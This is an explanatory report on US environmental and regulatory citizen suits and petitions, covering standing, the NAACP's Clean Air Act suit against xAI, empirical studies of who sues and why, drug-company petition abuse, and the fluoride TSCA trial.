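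The associations also argued that they had standing because they had spent money studying the drug's risks and informing the public about them. The Court replied that a group can't create standing by paying for research and advocacy against a decision it opposes. It did not consider whether FDA was right about the drug, and it accepted that there might be nobody with standing to challenge FDA's decision, in which case the objectors would have to turn to Congress, the president or the voters.

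These rules apply only in federal courts. State courts can set their own, so the nonprofits suing five AI developers in California can rely on having diverted money from other work.

### Do citizen suits take over the president's job?

Opponents of citizen suits argue that they are unconstitutional because Article II gives the executive power to the president, who "shall take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". On this view, that power includes deciding whether to punish someone who breaks a federal law. They object that a private group seeking penalties payable to the Treasury makes this choice without answering to voters. In his dissent in *Laidlaw*, Justice Antonin Scalia warned that such a group becomes a "self-appointed mini-EPA". Justice Anthony Kennedy joined the majority but called the constitutional questions "difficult and fundamental".

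Supporters reply that Congress let the executive influence these cases. Officials receive notice, can join any suit, and can block a new one by prosecuting the violation themselves. The plaintiffs also sue over their own injuries, and private enforcement of public laws has a long history in the United States, though opponents dispute how relevant that history is.

The NAACP's suit against xAI is testing this argument in court. The group gave notice on 13 February 2026 and sued exactly 60 days later, according to the timeline in The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). Mississippi's environmental agency had concluded that the temporary turbines did not need permits. In June, the US Justice Department asked to join the case and then have it dismissed, arguing that shutting down the turbines could harm national security because the military uses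 Grok, xAI's chatbot.

The Justice Department accepted that people can sue under civil rights and antitrust laws, where they usually seek some remedy for themselves. But it argued that suits seeking penalties for the Treasury are different. It said the diligent prosecution bar does not solve the problem, because if the government can stop the NAACP's suit only by prosecuting xAI itself, it can't choose to have no prosecution at all.

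This reading would give the government a power that Congress did not write into the Clean Air Act. The False Claims Act, which lets private parties sue over fraud against the government, expressly allows officials to have such a suit dismissed. *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits*, an analysis by the environmental law firm Beveridge & Diamond, notes that the department was asking the court to find a similar power implied in the Clean Air Act. According to *Quick Takes*, from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, no court had accepted the department's central argument.

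Judge Debra Brown rejected it on 19 October. According to *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026), she reasoned that Congress meant citizens to be able to sue when regulators decline to, and gave the government one way to prevent such a suit, which is to prosecute diligently. EPA had brought no case against xAI. Four days after the ruling, the department filed a claim against the NAACP within the same lawsuit, asking Brown to declare that the case can't continue over the government's objection.

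On 30 October, Brown also refused xAI's own request to dismiss the case, holding that the citizen suit clause does not violate Article II. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes her explanation that citizen plaintiffs sue in their own name and "seek penalties that redress harm to themselves", so they aren't using the government's executive power. She has not yet decided whether xAI needed permits.

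Brown's decision does not bind other judges, and an appeal would go to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, which is divided on the issue. In a 2024 case against ExxonMobil, eight of its judges expressed concern that citizen suits could usurp the executive's role. Seven disagreed, partly because the government supported that suit, which it does not do here. A separate challenge in Tennessee ended without a ruling in August 2026, when an environmental group dropped its sewage suit against the city of Springfield, according to Pacific Legal Foundation (2026), which represented the city.

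Brown's answer also depends on *Laidlaw*, which treated a payment to the Treasury as a remedy for the plaintiff. The Justice Department has reserved the right to argue on appeal that *Laidlaw* was wrong. If the Supreme Court agreed, citizens could lose the power to seek penalties. They would be more likely to keep the power to seek orders against pollution that harms them, since an order to stop polluting a river directly helps the people who fish there. But the department wants a right to end the whole case, including the NAACP's request for an order to stop the turbines.

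## Who brings citizen suits, and what are they after?

Environmental groups with long litigation experience bring most of the citizen suits that researchers have counted. They win often enough to suggest that most of their cases have some legal basis. Court records show less clearly whether a group wanted to stop a violation, set a precedent, delay a project or raise money.

### Who sues whom

*What We Learned From 25,775 Environmental Lawsuits* (Rea 2025) examines environmental civil suits in US federal courts since 1988. Such suits are rare, making up only 415 of the 266,080 federal civil cases in 2022, and their annual number has fallen since the late 1980s. The federal government brought the most, followed very closely by environmental groups and then by companies, and together the three brought 73.9 per cent of the total. The government mostly sued companies, while environmental groups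 mostly sued the government and, less often, companies and trade associations. The groups concentrated on land use and conservation rather than waste and pollution, and the Forest Service faced more suits than any other agency, including EPA.

Rea's total far exceeds the number of citizen suits because it includes government enforcement and ordinary business disputes. Just over half of the companies' suits were against other companies, often over who should pay to clean up waste. Win rates also can't show whether a river or forest was better off afterwards.

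*Reevaluating Environmental Citizen Suits in Theory and Practice* (Adelman and Glicksman, 2020) examines the two environmental laws that produce the most litigation. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. The Endangered Species Act protects species the government has listed as endangered or threatened. The study covers a sample of 462 trial-court and 334 appeal decisions under NEPA from 2001 to 2015, and every Endangered Species Act decision the researchers could find from 2001 to 2016 (521 in trial courts and 158 on appeal). It uses "citizen suit" broadly, so these figures include ordinary challenges to an agency's decision.

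Environmental groups brought nearly 80 per cent of the trial-court cases under both laws, and local groups brought more than national ones. Nearly all the defendants were federal agencies, since NEPA binds only agencies and few of the species cases targeted private parties.

Adelman and Glicksman counted written decisions, so they missed most cases that settled. Congress's audit office, which they cite, counted 141 suits between 2005 and 2015 over missed deadlines for protecting species. The plaintiffs got a settlement or a court order in about three quarters of them, but judges issued opinions in only nine.

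Suits against polluters under the Clean Water Act are harder to count. Gardner (2025), in *Organized Interests in Private Enforcement*, explains that the courts' published statistics combine all environmental suits and that the Justice Department's records miss many of them. He instead obtained EPA's database of the required notices of intent to sue and matched the 2003–2012 notices with court filings. Of the 2,907 notices in his main analysis, 1,108 led to a suit.

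Groups that sent at least 50 notices over the decade accounted for more than a third of the total. Plaintiffs who averaged more than one notice a year accounted for well over half. Earlier studies based on Justice Department records attributed only about a third of cases to interest groups.

Gardner's data don't show what happened after the other 1,799 notices. Some polluters may have fixed the problem or paid to settle, and some plaintiffs may have given up. The defendants were companies and public bodies accused of polluting water. Gardner did not measure their resources, so his results can't show whether groups target those least able to fight back.

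| Cases | What counts as success | Environmental groups | Other plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rea, all environmental suits since 1988 | Winning the case | About 50% | Federal government about 70%; companies just over a third, excluding suits against other companies |
| Adelman and Glicksman, NEPA trials | Winning at least one claim | 35% | 16% |
| Adelman and Glicksman, Endangered Species Act trials | Winning at least one claim | 40% | 34% |
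| Gardner, Clean Water Act suits (estimates) | A settlement, consent decree or judgment for the plaintiff | About 50% for the most active groups | About 70% for one-time plaintiffs |

Environmental groups won 35 per cent of their NEPA cases, slightly more than the average challenger, since agencies win about 70 per cent of all suits against them. The groups also won twice as often as others who sued under NEPA. This is evidence against the claim that they mostly file frivolous suits.

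### Choosing a case for its wider effects

In strategic litigation, a plaintiff chooses a case for what it could change beyond the violation itself. The river group that found Alder Plating's zinc violations may simply want cleaner water. But it may also want its regional appeals court to rule that one breach of a monthly average counts as 30 days of violations, which would raise the possible penalties for every plant in the region. Or it may want news coverage just before the state renews its permits.

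Gardner found signs that large groups do sue to change the law. He estimates that the most active groups turned 56 per cent of their notices into suits, compared with 32 per cent for one-time plaintiffs, but won less often. The gap in success rates was widest in the most conservative appeals circuits, where he estimates that the most active groups won about 12 per cent of the time and one-time plaintiffs about 70 per cent. He attributes this to large groups trying out new legal arguments, which conservative judges tend to reject, while one-time plaintiffs rely on settled law. But Gardner could not compare the quality of the arguments, so the groups may simply have brought weaker cases. His estimates for the most active groups are also for a plaintiff with 200 notices, and only two plaintiffs reached that level.

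Groups also consider which judges will hear a case. In a 1974 memo that Gardner found in the Sierra Club's archives, the group's lawyers called one appeals court a "good Court". If groups choose cases this way, a serious violation may go unchallenged because it happened in a region where they expect unfavorable judges.

NEPA is useful to a group that wants to delay a project. The law requires a study but no particular result, so an agency that loses in court can usually redo the study and approve the same mine or pipeline. For the project's opponents, the extra time may be the main benefit of winning, because the developer may lose its funding or voters may elect a new government in the meantime. Plaintiffs challenge about a quarter of the full environmental impact statements for agencies' most significant projects, but only a tiny fraction of the shorter reviews. They may focus on big projects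 to delay them, or because their money is limited and those projects could do the most damage.

Delay is probably not the usual motive, though. A plaintiff who only wanted delay would have less reason to avoid weak cases, yet environmental groups won more often than other plaintiffs. Filing a NEPA suit also doesn't stop a project by itself, because the group still has to persuade a judge to halt it.

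### Three models of citizen suit

Adelman and Glicksman describe three models of what citizen suits do. Most suits are one-off disputes over a particular development or piece of land, and local groups often bring them because their members care about the place. In impact litigation, a group picks a case to settle a legal question that affects many other cases, such as whether an agency must consider the climate effects of burning the gas a new pipeline will carry.

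In the remaining model, the campaign, groups bring a series of suits about the same natural resource or government programme, sometimes over decades. In the 1990s, environmental groups sued repeatedly to protect the northern spotted owl, largely to save the old-growth forests where it lives. Other campaigns have concerned Pacific salmon, the Florida Everglades and the Navy's use of sonar near marine mammals. A few such cases can matter more than hundreds of small ones, so counting cases understates their importance.

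Congress let citizens sue in case officials were lax, and none of these models quite fits that purpose. Adelman and Glicksman found that citizen suits rarely target the laxest programmes. Only 12 per cent of the species cases and 15 per cent of the NEPA cases arose in conservative states, where the researchers expected support for environmental enforcement to be weakest. This evidence is indirect, because they classified states by their residents' politics rather than rating the programmes. Groups also have more agency decisions to challenge in western states, where much federal land lies. But Gardner found a similar gap in water pollution. Louisiana and Indiana, for example, had relatively few notices despite some of the highest levels of discharge.

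Citizen suits may check a lax administration more than a lax region. Under George W. Bush, whose administration favoured deregulation, environmental groups won 46 per cent of their NEPA trials and 47 per cent of their endangered-species trials. Under Obama, they won 23 and 32 per cent. Adelman and Glicksman suspect that agencies complied less carefully under Bush, but acknowledge that the groups may have chosen different cases or faced different judges.

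### Do groups sue for the money?

Greve (1990), in *The Private Enforcement of Environmental Law*, called citizen suit provisions "an off-budget entitlement program for the environmental movement". He argued that groups choose cases based on legal fees and negotiated payments from polluters, rather than the benefit to the environment. He described the result as an enforcement cartel because almost nobody else gains financially from enforcing the law.

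Settlements are central to this argument. Gardner explains that a polluter can agree to fund environmental projects instead of paying the Treasury, and that the groups that sue may oversee those projects. Alder faces a maximum penalty of about $2.46 million, but the river group might offer to settle for $60,000 in legal fees and $200,000 for a restoration project that it runs. Alder would pay about a tenth of the maximum, and the group would gain money and publicity from a case it could prove with Alder's own reports.

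Suppose a workshop upstream is secretly dumping solvents that do far more harm than Alder's zinc. It files no reports, so the group would have to pay for sampling and experts and might still lose. A group that needed money would sue Alder and leave the workshop alone. This is the strongest form of Greve's charge, because groups could neglect the worst pollution without breaking the law or bringing a false case.

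Gardner's results give this some support. The most active groups were almost certain to follow a notice with a suit in areas where EPA had already imposed many penalties. They may have been using EPA's evidence to get easy settlements, but they may also have thought the penalties too low. Gardner could not test how much the money mattered, because the court data on payments were too incomplete. Payments that a polluter agrees to before a suit begins don't appear in court records.

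But money does not explain most of what environmental groups do in court. They sue the federal government more often than any other defendant, and winning a NEPA suit does not lead to a penalty or make a polluter fund a project. The winner may recover legal fees, but Adelman and Glicksman report that groups often give up on collecting them because of disputes with the Justice Department. They base this on an interview with a lawyer at one environmental group, so it is weak evidence about other groups.

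The Clean Air Act offers a better test of whether groups sue because evidence is easy to get and penalties can fund projects. In 1990, Congress required more monitoring of air pollution and allowed some penalties to fund projects that reduce it. Gardner cites a study that found no discernible increase in suits afterward.

Even if a group sues Alder for the money, Alder still broke its permit, and the suit may stop the violation. The public loses out because nobody brings the harder case.

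### How drug companies use citizen petitions

Drug companies have used a right meant for the public to try to delay competitors. Anyone can file a citizen petition asking the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act, for example because a medicine is unsafe. When a company's exclusive rights to a drug are about to expire, it can file a petition against a generic, a cheaper copy awaiting approval. A delay of even a few months can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to the company, according to *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games* (2017).

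A petition can therefore be profitable even if its safety concerns have no merit and FDA rejects it. Suppose a company will lose $1 million of profit a day once a generic goes on sale. If a petition costs $500,000 to prepare and delays approval by 30 days, the company nets $29.5 million.

Carrier and Minniti (2016), in *Citizen Petitions*, examined every petition against a pending generic drug from 2011 to 2015. Makers of brand-name drugs filed 92 per cent of the petitions, and FDA denied the same share. The timing of the petitions is harder to explain innocently than the high denial rate, which could just mean that companies are too optimistic. Companies filed 39 per cent of the petitions within six months of a patent or other exclusive right expiring, and FDA granted only 2 per cent of these. Bayer filed one the day before its patent on Mirena, a contraceptive device, expired. Teva filed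 eight to delay a generic version of its multiple sclerosis drug Copaxone.

FDA approved six generics on the same day it denied a petition against them, and another 17 in the same month. This suggests, but does not prove, that the agency had held back some approvals until it answered the petitions.

FDA's own figures are less one-sided. *FDA Cracking Down on Attempts to Delay Entry*, published by RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, reports that FDA denied 67 per cent of the 124 petitions it resolved between 2008 and 2013, granted 6 per cent in full and granted 25 per cent in part. The two counts cover different periods and probably treat mixed decisions differently. About three in ten of these petitions contained something the agency accepted, so a ban on companies' petitions could block some useful warnings.

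In 2007, Congress tried to limit the delays by setting a deadline for FDA's decisions. RAPS (2016) reported that the agency later told Congress it had generally met the deadline, but partly by taking staff off other work, including other citizen petitions. Someone with a genuine safety concern about another product may therefore have waited longer for an answer.

### Did outsiders choose worse species than the agency?

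Petitions to protect species under the Endangered Species Act could be misused in a similar way. Anyone can ask the Fish and Wildlife Service to list a species, and can sue if the agency misses its deadline for responding. Since listing can restrict building, people who oppose a housing project have a reason to look for a rare plant on the site. If they often petitioned without good evidence, the species they proposed should have been less threatened than those the agency chose.

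Biber and Brosi (2010), in *Officious Intermeddlers or Citizen Experts?*, tested this and found that the species outsiders chose deserved protection at least as much as those the agency chose. They used the agency's ratings of how threatened each species was and whether protecting it would conflict with development. Species that were the subject of lawsuits were more threatened than other species. Petitioned species were about as threatened as those the agency chose, according to Adelman and Glicksman's summary of the study. The agency eventually protected 36 per cent of the species that outsiders petitioned for between 1973 and 1994, compared with 21 per cent of those in its own top candidate categories.

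The comparison of 36 with 21 per cent probably makes the petitioners look better than they should. The agency has acknowledged that it lacked the money to list hundreds of species that qualified, so many of its own candidates failed for lack of funds rather than merit. The threat ratings are better evidence, but the agency rates only species it has listed, which leaves out any poor petitions it rejected.

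Petitioned species were also more likely to conflict with development. Critics could take this as evidence that petitioners really wanted to block building projects, but a petitioner with that motive can still be right that a species is threatened. The legal test is the threat to the species, and petitioners did as well on it as the agency. Biber and Brosi suggest that political pressure may lead officials to avoid species that conflict with development, in which case outsiders may be the only ones likely to propose them.

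Even well-founded petitions can cause trouble if they arrive in bulk. In July 2012, the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, petitioned for 53 amphibians and reptiles at once. Gary Frazer of the Fish and Wildlife Service told Nature (2012) that citizen involvement was essential, but that such "mega-petitions" could be a problem because the agency had to coordinate experts across the country.

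### Which features of a right to sue invite misuse?

Challenges are most open to misuse when a rule or practice holds up the disputed decision while they are pending. A drug company profits from every day that FDA spends on its petition, so it can gain from a challenge it expects to lose. By contrast, someone who petitions for a rare plant gets no protection for it unless the government agrees to list it. A deadline helps only a little. FDA later had to meet a 150-day limit, but a company that gains $1 million from each day of delay could still make up to $150 million.

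Standing rules do little to stop competitors from suing, because a company losing sales to a rival has an obvious financial injury. In some US cases, the plaintiff's interest must also arguably be one that the law was meant to protect or regulate. This requirement is a better way to exclude a company that uses a safety law only to protect its market share.

Private settlements carry a different danger, because a group can drop a public claim in exchange for money it controls. Judges and officials can review a settlement once a suit is filed, but many disputes end before then. A rule requiring plaintiffs to publish all payments, including those agreed before filing, would discourage bad bargains and let researchers test Greve's charge properly.

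Sending penalties to the Treasury removes the most direct financial motive for suing. When Congress debated the Clean Water Act, supporters proposed letting citizens keep a share of the fines, but the final law left this out. But few people without a cause or an organisation behind them will pay to enforce the law. Enforcement then follows the priorities of established groups, so in many polluted places no one sues.

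More than anything else, a clear legal standard keeps a plaintiff's motives from mattering. If Alder's reports show more zinc than its permit allows, the judge doesn't need to know whether the group wanted clean water, a precedent or a donation. Under a vaguer standard, defending against even a weak claim could cost so much that Alder would pay to settle it.

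## Do citizen suits add to agency enforcement or replace it?

Citizen suits seem to add to agency enforcement in some ways and replace it in others. The main statistical study suggests that they lead officials to inspect polluters more often but punish them less. It is less certain whether pollution falls as a result. Suits against agencies over missed deadlines have set the timetable for some rules, but there is little sign that they dictated what the rules said.

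### How officials might respond

The state regulator has 60 days to decide what to do after it receives the river group's notice about Alder Plating. Officials may be embarrassed that a volunteer found violations in reports they already had, and take Alder to court themselves. That would be crowding in, where private enforcement leads to more public enforcement. They may instead leave the case to the group to save money, which would be crowding out, where private enforcement replaces public enforcement.

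In *Precluding Preclusion*, Samuels (2013) concludes from the legislative record that Congress wanted citizen suits to prompt agencies to act, and to make up for their inaction if that failed. Opponents in the Senate warned that the suits would burden agencies and keep them from their duties. In *Private Watchdogs*, Hookano (1987), then a senior Justice Department official, complained that citizen suits could force prosecutors into cases they would have handled differently or left alone, though he acknowledged that such problems were "still largely hypothetical".

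Private suits can also make it harder for an agency to bargain with a violator. In *Gwaltney*, the Supreme Court gave a hypothetical in which EPA waived a polluter's penalties in return for expensive equipment that the law did not require. If citizens could sue for those penalties later, polluters would have less reason to accept such offers.

California's water regulator has seen citizen suits both add to its enforcement and replace it. In 2011, the State Water Resources Control Board's Office of Enforcement reviewed 60 notices of intent to sue and concluded that most citizen suits dealt with violations its staff lacked the resources to pursue. But in a few cases, staff had deliberately left a polluter to a citizen group because of their own workload and their confidence in the group. They also relied on the group to check that the polluter complied with the settlement. The office questioned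 whether this was appropriate where serious sewage spills continued. Its admission that staff left some cases to citizen groups is more persuasive than its favourable overall conclusion, because an agency has an interest in reporting that citizen suits haven't reduced its own enforcement.

### More inspections, fewer sanctions

The effect of citizen suits on agency enforcement is hard to measure because both respond to pollution. A state with many dirty factories will probably have many suits and many inspections, even if neither affects the other. Conversely, if groups sue mainly where officials are lax, the suits will seem to have caused the laxity.

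Langpap and Shimshack (2010), in *Private citizen suits and public enforcement*, tried to get around this problem with "judicial instruments". An instrument is something that changes how often citizens sue but has no other connection to what officials do. For example, if two states have equally polluted rivers and equally strict regulators, but judges in one are more receptive to environmental plaintiffs, groups there might file ten suits a year instead of four. If officials in that state also inspect more plants, the additional suits are a likely cause, since pollution and strictness are the same in both. In practice, researchers first estimate how much of the variation in suits is due to the courts, then test whether that part predicts inspections and sanctions.

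The method works only if courts influence where people sue. Gardner later found that they do: notices of intent to sue were more common in regions with more liberal appeals judges. The method also requires that judges affect officials only through citizen suits, which is harder to defend. Agencies also take polluters to court, and they consider a judge's likely reaction when negotiating penalties. Receptive judges would probably make officials more willing to impose sanctions, in which case the method would understate crowding out. But polluters might also give in earlier to avoid those judges, leaving fewer violations to punish.

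Langpap and Shimshack found that private suits increased public monitoring but significantly reduced public sanctions. One plausible reason is that an inspector can check a group's allegation in a day, while a contested penalty may occupy an agency's lawyers for years, and the group has already offered to litigate. Sanctions could also fall because a citizen suit has made a polluter install better equipment, which gives the state less reason to fine it.

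Gardner points out that their analysis counted only filed suits. It therefore provides little evidence about the effect of notices that never led to a suit, which were the majority in Gardner's own data.

### What happens to total deterrence

Polluters may face more pressure overall even if officials impose fewer sanctions, because citizen suits are also costly. Suppose that, without active citizen groups, a plant like Alder has a 20 per cent chance each year of a state fine averaging $200,000, an expected cost of $40,000 a year. Once groups start suing plants in the area, the state does less and the chance of a fine falls to 12 per cent, which reduces the expected cost of fines to $24,000. If a citizen suit would cost the plant $260,000, the sum the river group might accept from Alder, the plant's total expected cost rises only if the chance of a suit is above about 6 per cent a year.

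Langpap and Shimshack's result shows that citizen suits reduce public sanctions, but whether total deterrence rises depends on how far those sanctions fall and how often groups sue. The extra inspections may not make up for the lost fines. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that an additional fine improved compliance substantially more than an additional inspection, and they detected no effect from non-monetary sanctions. Inspections still matter because officials can't fine a plant for violations they don't know about. Gray and Shimshack (2011) concluded in their research review, *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*, that public monitoring and enforcement together reduce emissions as well as violations.

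When an agency doesn't collect a fine, a citizen suit rarely produces one in its place. California's water regulator found no civil penalties in any of the court-approved settlements it reviewed. The polluters instead paid for legal fees, environmental projects and checks on their future compliance. These payments still hurt the polluter, but their size depends on what the group that sued wants and how badly the polluter wants to settle.

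Losing public sanctions would matter more under California's SB 53, where private groups could at most ask for a court order. If the attorney general left a case to them, the developer would face no fine.

### Did citizen suits reduce sewage spills?

Since 2007, California has required its sewage systems to report every spill to a public database. Green Nylen, Sherman and colleagues (2016), in *Citizen Enforcement and Sanitary Sewer Overflows in California*, found 90 citizen actions over spills between 1996 and mid-2015, including some that the parties settled without a lawsuit. Three groups took part in 86 per cent of the actions.

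The actions targeted 88 of the state's 1,093 systems. This 8 per cent reported 60 per cent of all spills, partly because they tended to be large systems. They also had more spills per mile of sewer than other systems, so the groups were not pursuing well-run systems over trivial faults.

After citizens acted, spills per mile fell in 81 per cent of the cases that the researchers could compare. The amount of sewage reaching rivers and other surface water per person served fell in 60 per cent of cases and rose in the rest. Sewer systems that had faced no citizen action also improved, but by less.

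This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Green Nylen and Kiparsky (2016), in *Of sewage spills and citizen suits*, explain that new state rules on managing sewers, which took effect in 2007, probably drove much of the improvement. Badly performing systems had the most to gain from those rules and were also the ones citizens were most likely to sue. A group may also sue after an unusually bad year, when the next year would probably have been better anyway. The researchers describe their results as consistent with citizen suits having helped, but do not claim to have proved it.

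The settlements make it more plausible that the suits helped. They commonly required cities to inspect and maintain their pipes, and 29 per cent funded grants or loans to replace the private pipes that connect homes to the sewer. Only three of the 70 settlements with payment terms included civil penalties, whereas state officials often asked only for a penalty rather than repairs. Some cities said they had already planned the work, so it is unclear how many of the promised repairs were new.

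Green Nylen and colleagues also looked for duplication. For about two thirds of the 88 systems, officials took no formal action within two years before or after the citizens did. The citizen groups may have enforced the law where officials would not have, or officials may have left enforcement to them. In 21 citizen actions, the government brought a separate case within that period, and in 12 of these it acted only after the citizens had begun. Some of those 12 government cases may reflect crowding in, although officials could already have been preparing them.

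### When the government settles a case that citizens started

Officials sometimes bring their own case after a citizen suit has begun, a practice called overfiling. Suppose a year into the river group's suit against Alder, EPA sues the company over the same zinc violations and quickly reaches a settlement that a judge approves. The diligent prosecution bar does not apply, because the group sued first. But Alder can now ask the court to dismiss the group's case under claim preclusion, a rule that stops people from suing again over a claim that a court has finally decided.

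Alder must show that both cases are about the same violations and that the approved settlement counts as a final judgment, which is usually easy. It must also show that EPA in effect represented the group, although the group had no part in the settlement. According to Samuels, most appeals courts that have considered the question side with the polluter. The Seventh Circuit also asks whether the government prosecuted the case diligently. In 1985, the Fourth Circuit refused to dismiss a citizen suit that came first.

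Overfiling gives a polluter a reason to look for whichever opponent will settle for less. The evidence on whether officials accept weaker settlements is thin and mixed. Laidlaw settled with South Carolina for about a quarter of the penalty that the judge later set in the citizens' case. But in a 1980s case against the chemical company J.T. Baker, a student group agreed to a settlement that did not require the company to comply fully with its permit. EPA and the Justice Department joined the case and renegotiated the settlement. Hookano, who described the episode, knew of no other like it.

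Disputes like these attract attention because a settlement was unusually weak, so they reveal little about typical settlements. Counts of wins and losses can also mislead. If a judge dismisses the river group's suit because EPA has settled with Alder, the group appears to have lost, even if its suit prompted EPA to act.

### Deadline suits and "sue and settle"

Most suits against agencies over missed deadlines end in a settlement, a practice that critics call "sue and settle". The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argued in 2013 that agencies were using such suits to make rules "behind closed doors". In its account, an environmental group sues an agency that shares its aims, and the two negotiate a court-enforceable timetable without the companies that will have to obey the resulting rule. The Chamber counted 71 such settlements between 2009 and 2012 and linked them to more than 100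 new rules.

Defenders reply that Congress set the deadlines. An agency that has plainly missed one will probably lose in court, so it gives up little by settling except further delay. EPA must publish proposed Clean Air Act settlements for public comment, and people can comment again on the rule itself. These safeguards make it harder to settle a rule's content in secret, though they don't let companies into the negotiations.

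In 2014, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, examined the 32 major rules that EPA issued between mid-2008 and mid-2013. Nine of them followed settlements of suits over missed deadlines, all under the Clean Air Act. None of the seven settlements dictated a rule's final content. GAO concluded that the suits had a limited effect on EPA's rulemaking and mostly affected the office that sets air quality standards. GAO later reviewed suits over endangered species and found that those settlements also mostly set timetables.

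GAO based its conclusion about priorities partly on information from EPA officials, who had reason to play down outside influence. A tight timetable can also affect a rule's content, for instance by leaving less time to study a cheaper alternative. Still, GAO's findings are hard to reconcile with the claim that settlements routinely let outsiders write rules.

The complaint about priorities is stronger, because if an agency has missed fifty deadlines and can meet only ten, the groups that sue help choose which ten. In 2011, the Fish and Wildlife Service settled with environmental groups and agreed to decide whether to protect hundreds of species, including 251 already on its waiting list. The settlements set deadlines for the decisions but left the agency free to refuse protection. In 2015, it concluded that one of these species, the greater sage grouse, did not need protection.

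Scott Pruitt, who headed EPA under President Trump, issued a directive against "sue and settle" in 2017, and the Biden administration withdrew it in 2022. Publicizing settlements more, as the directive required, would address much of the complaint about secrecy. But refusing to settle would only make the agency spend more of its budget defending missed deadlines.

### What has happened since 2025?

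Federal environmental enforcement has fallen sharply since President Trump returned to office, making it possible to see whether private suits fill the gap. In March 2025, EPA told its enforcement staff not to shut down any stage of energy production unless the law expressly required it or there was an imminent and substantial threat to health. The Environmental Integrity Project, an advocacy group, counted 16 civil suits that the Justice Department filed on EPA's behalf in the first year of Trump's second term. The department had filed 67 in President Biden's first year and 86 in the first year of Trump's first term. These counts don't include the many violations that EPA handles without going to court.

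Earlier evidence suggests that citizen groups will make up only part of the difference. Gardner estimates that in states with many environmental groups, the chance of a notice of intent to sue in a given county and year was about 0.8 percentage points higher where EPA had found few violations. That is a noticeable but small increase on the average of about 4.4 per cent. The most active groups were also most likely to sue where EPA had already imposed penalties. If these patterns hold now, groups will send more notices but take a smaller share of them to court.

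The number of environmental suits in federal court also changed little between 2001 and 2016, although George W. Bush and Barack Obama had very different enforcement policies. Environmental groups won more of their cases under Bush, so they may have stronger cases when an administration is lax but lack the money to bring more of them.

Citizen groups might be able to file enough suits to offset the drop in federal cases. The Justice Department filed 51 fewer cases in the first year of Trump's second term than in the first year of Biden's term. The notices in Gardner's data led to about 110 Clean Water Act suits a year, so groups would have to file nearly 50% more to make up the difference. But federal cases cover several laws and often involve larger polluters, and groups may need their own experts to provide evidence that EPA once supplied.

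Evidence on citizen suits since 2025 so far comes mostly from individual cases. The NAACP's suit against xAI fits the idea of gap-filling, but federal officials have tried to end it, so the NAACP now has to fight the government as well as the alleged polluter. People debating crowding in and crowding out mostly assume that officials will join private enforcers or stand aside, not oppose them.

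## Can outsiders win on the science?

Outsiders have occasionally persuaded a court to reject an official finding that something is safe, but the wins took years and one did not last. Most citizen suits don't dispute whether something is safe, because a group suing a polluter like Alder Plating only has to show that the company exceeded its permit. A biologist who thinks Heron's developer reached the wrong conclusion has to argue about the evidence. Her closest precedents are challenges to official findings on drinking water, weedkillers, genetically modified crops and nuclear plants. Objectors in those cases did best when they could show that an agency had not followed its own method.

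### The fluoride petition

Section 21 of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) lets anyone ask EPA to restrict a chemical. EPA has 90 days to answer. If it refuses or does not reply, the petitioner has 60 days to sue, and the judge then decides the question afresh, without deferring to EPA. The petitioner must prove that the chemical more likely than not poses an "unreasonable risk", and the judge may not consider costs or other "nonrisk factors". If the judge agrees with the petitioner, the judge orders EPA to start writing a rule, but EPA still chooses what the rule requires, from a warning label to a ban.

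On 22 November 2016, the environmental group Food & Water Watch, the Fluoride Action Network and others petitioned EPA to ban the addition of fluoride to drinking water, arguing that fluoride lowers children's IQ. Many US water systems add it to prevent tooth decay, at a recommended level of 0.7 milligrams per litre. EPA refused the petition 87 days later, and the petitioners sued. Their case appears to be the first section 21 case to reach trial.

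Edward Chen, a federal judge in San Francisco, heard expert witnesses for seven days in June 2020. He then paused the case because new studies were appearing and the National Toxicology Program, a federal body that assesses whether substances are toxic, was finishing a large review of fluoride. The petitioners asked EPA to reconsider in the meantime, and it refused again. Chen restarted the case in October 2022 and held a second trial, lasting ten days, in early 2024. He ruled for the petitioners on 24 September 2024, seven years and ten months after they filed the petition.

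### The judge's reasoning on dose and margin

In its *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California followed the steps that EPA uses for other chemicals. An assessor estimates the hazard level, which is the dose at which a chemical starts to do harm, and divides it by the estimated dose people take in to get a margin. EPA requires a minimum margin because some people are more sensitive than others and the data are uncertain. If the margin is too small, the chemical poses a risk, and the assessor decides whether that risk is unreasonable. A chemical can therefore be found to pose a risk even if nobody has shown that it does harm at the dose people receive.

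The toxicology programme had reviewed 72 studies of people and found that fluoride at 1.5 milligrams per litre or more was associated with lower IQ in children. EPA's own expert accepted that fluoride is harmful at some dose. The two sides mainly disagreed about lower doses. The programme said there was too little evidence to tell whether 0.7 milligrams per litre affects IQ.

Chen first relied on an analysis that pooled data on individual mothers and children. It linked each 0.28 milligrams of fluoride per litre of a pregnant woman's urine to a loss of one IQ point in her child. The median for pregnant women in the United States was 0.8 milligrams per litre, so many were well above that hazard level. EPA objected that urine also contains fluoride from tea, toothpaste and food. Chen replied that under TSCA the agency should consider people's total exposure, and that fluoridated water was probably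 the largest source.

He then tested the result with an assumption that favoured EPA, setting the hazard level at 4 milligrams per litre of drinking water, where hardly anyone disputed the association with lower IQ. Dividing 4 by 0.7 gives a margin of about 5.7. EPA's default minimum is 10, which would make 0.4 milligrams the highest safe level. Chen thought a margin of 100 was more appropriate, because studies had observed harm at 4 milligrams rather than finding that dose harmless. That would put the safe level at 0.04 milligrams.

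Chen found the risk unreasonable because losing even one or two IQ points can affect a person's education and earnings, and because the exposed group included more than two million pregnant women and babies. EPA had acted on other chemicals to protect 500 people or fewer. But he wrote that he was not concluding with certainty that fluoridated water is harmful.

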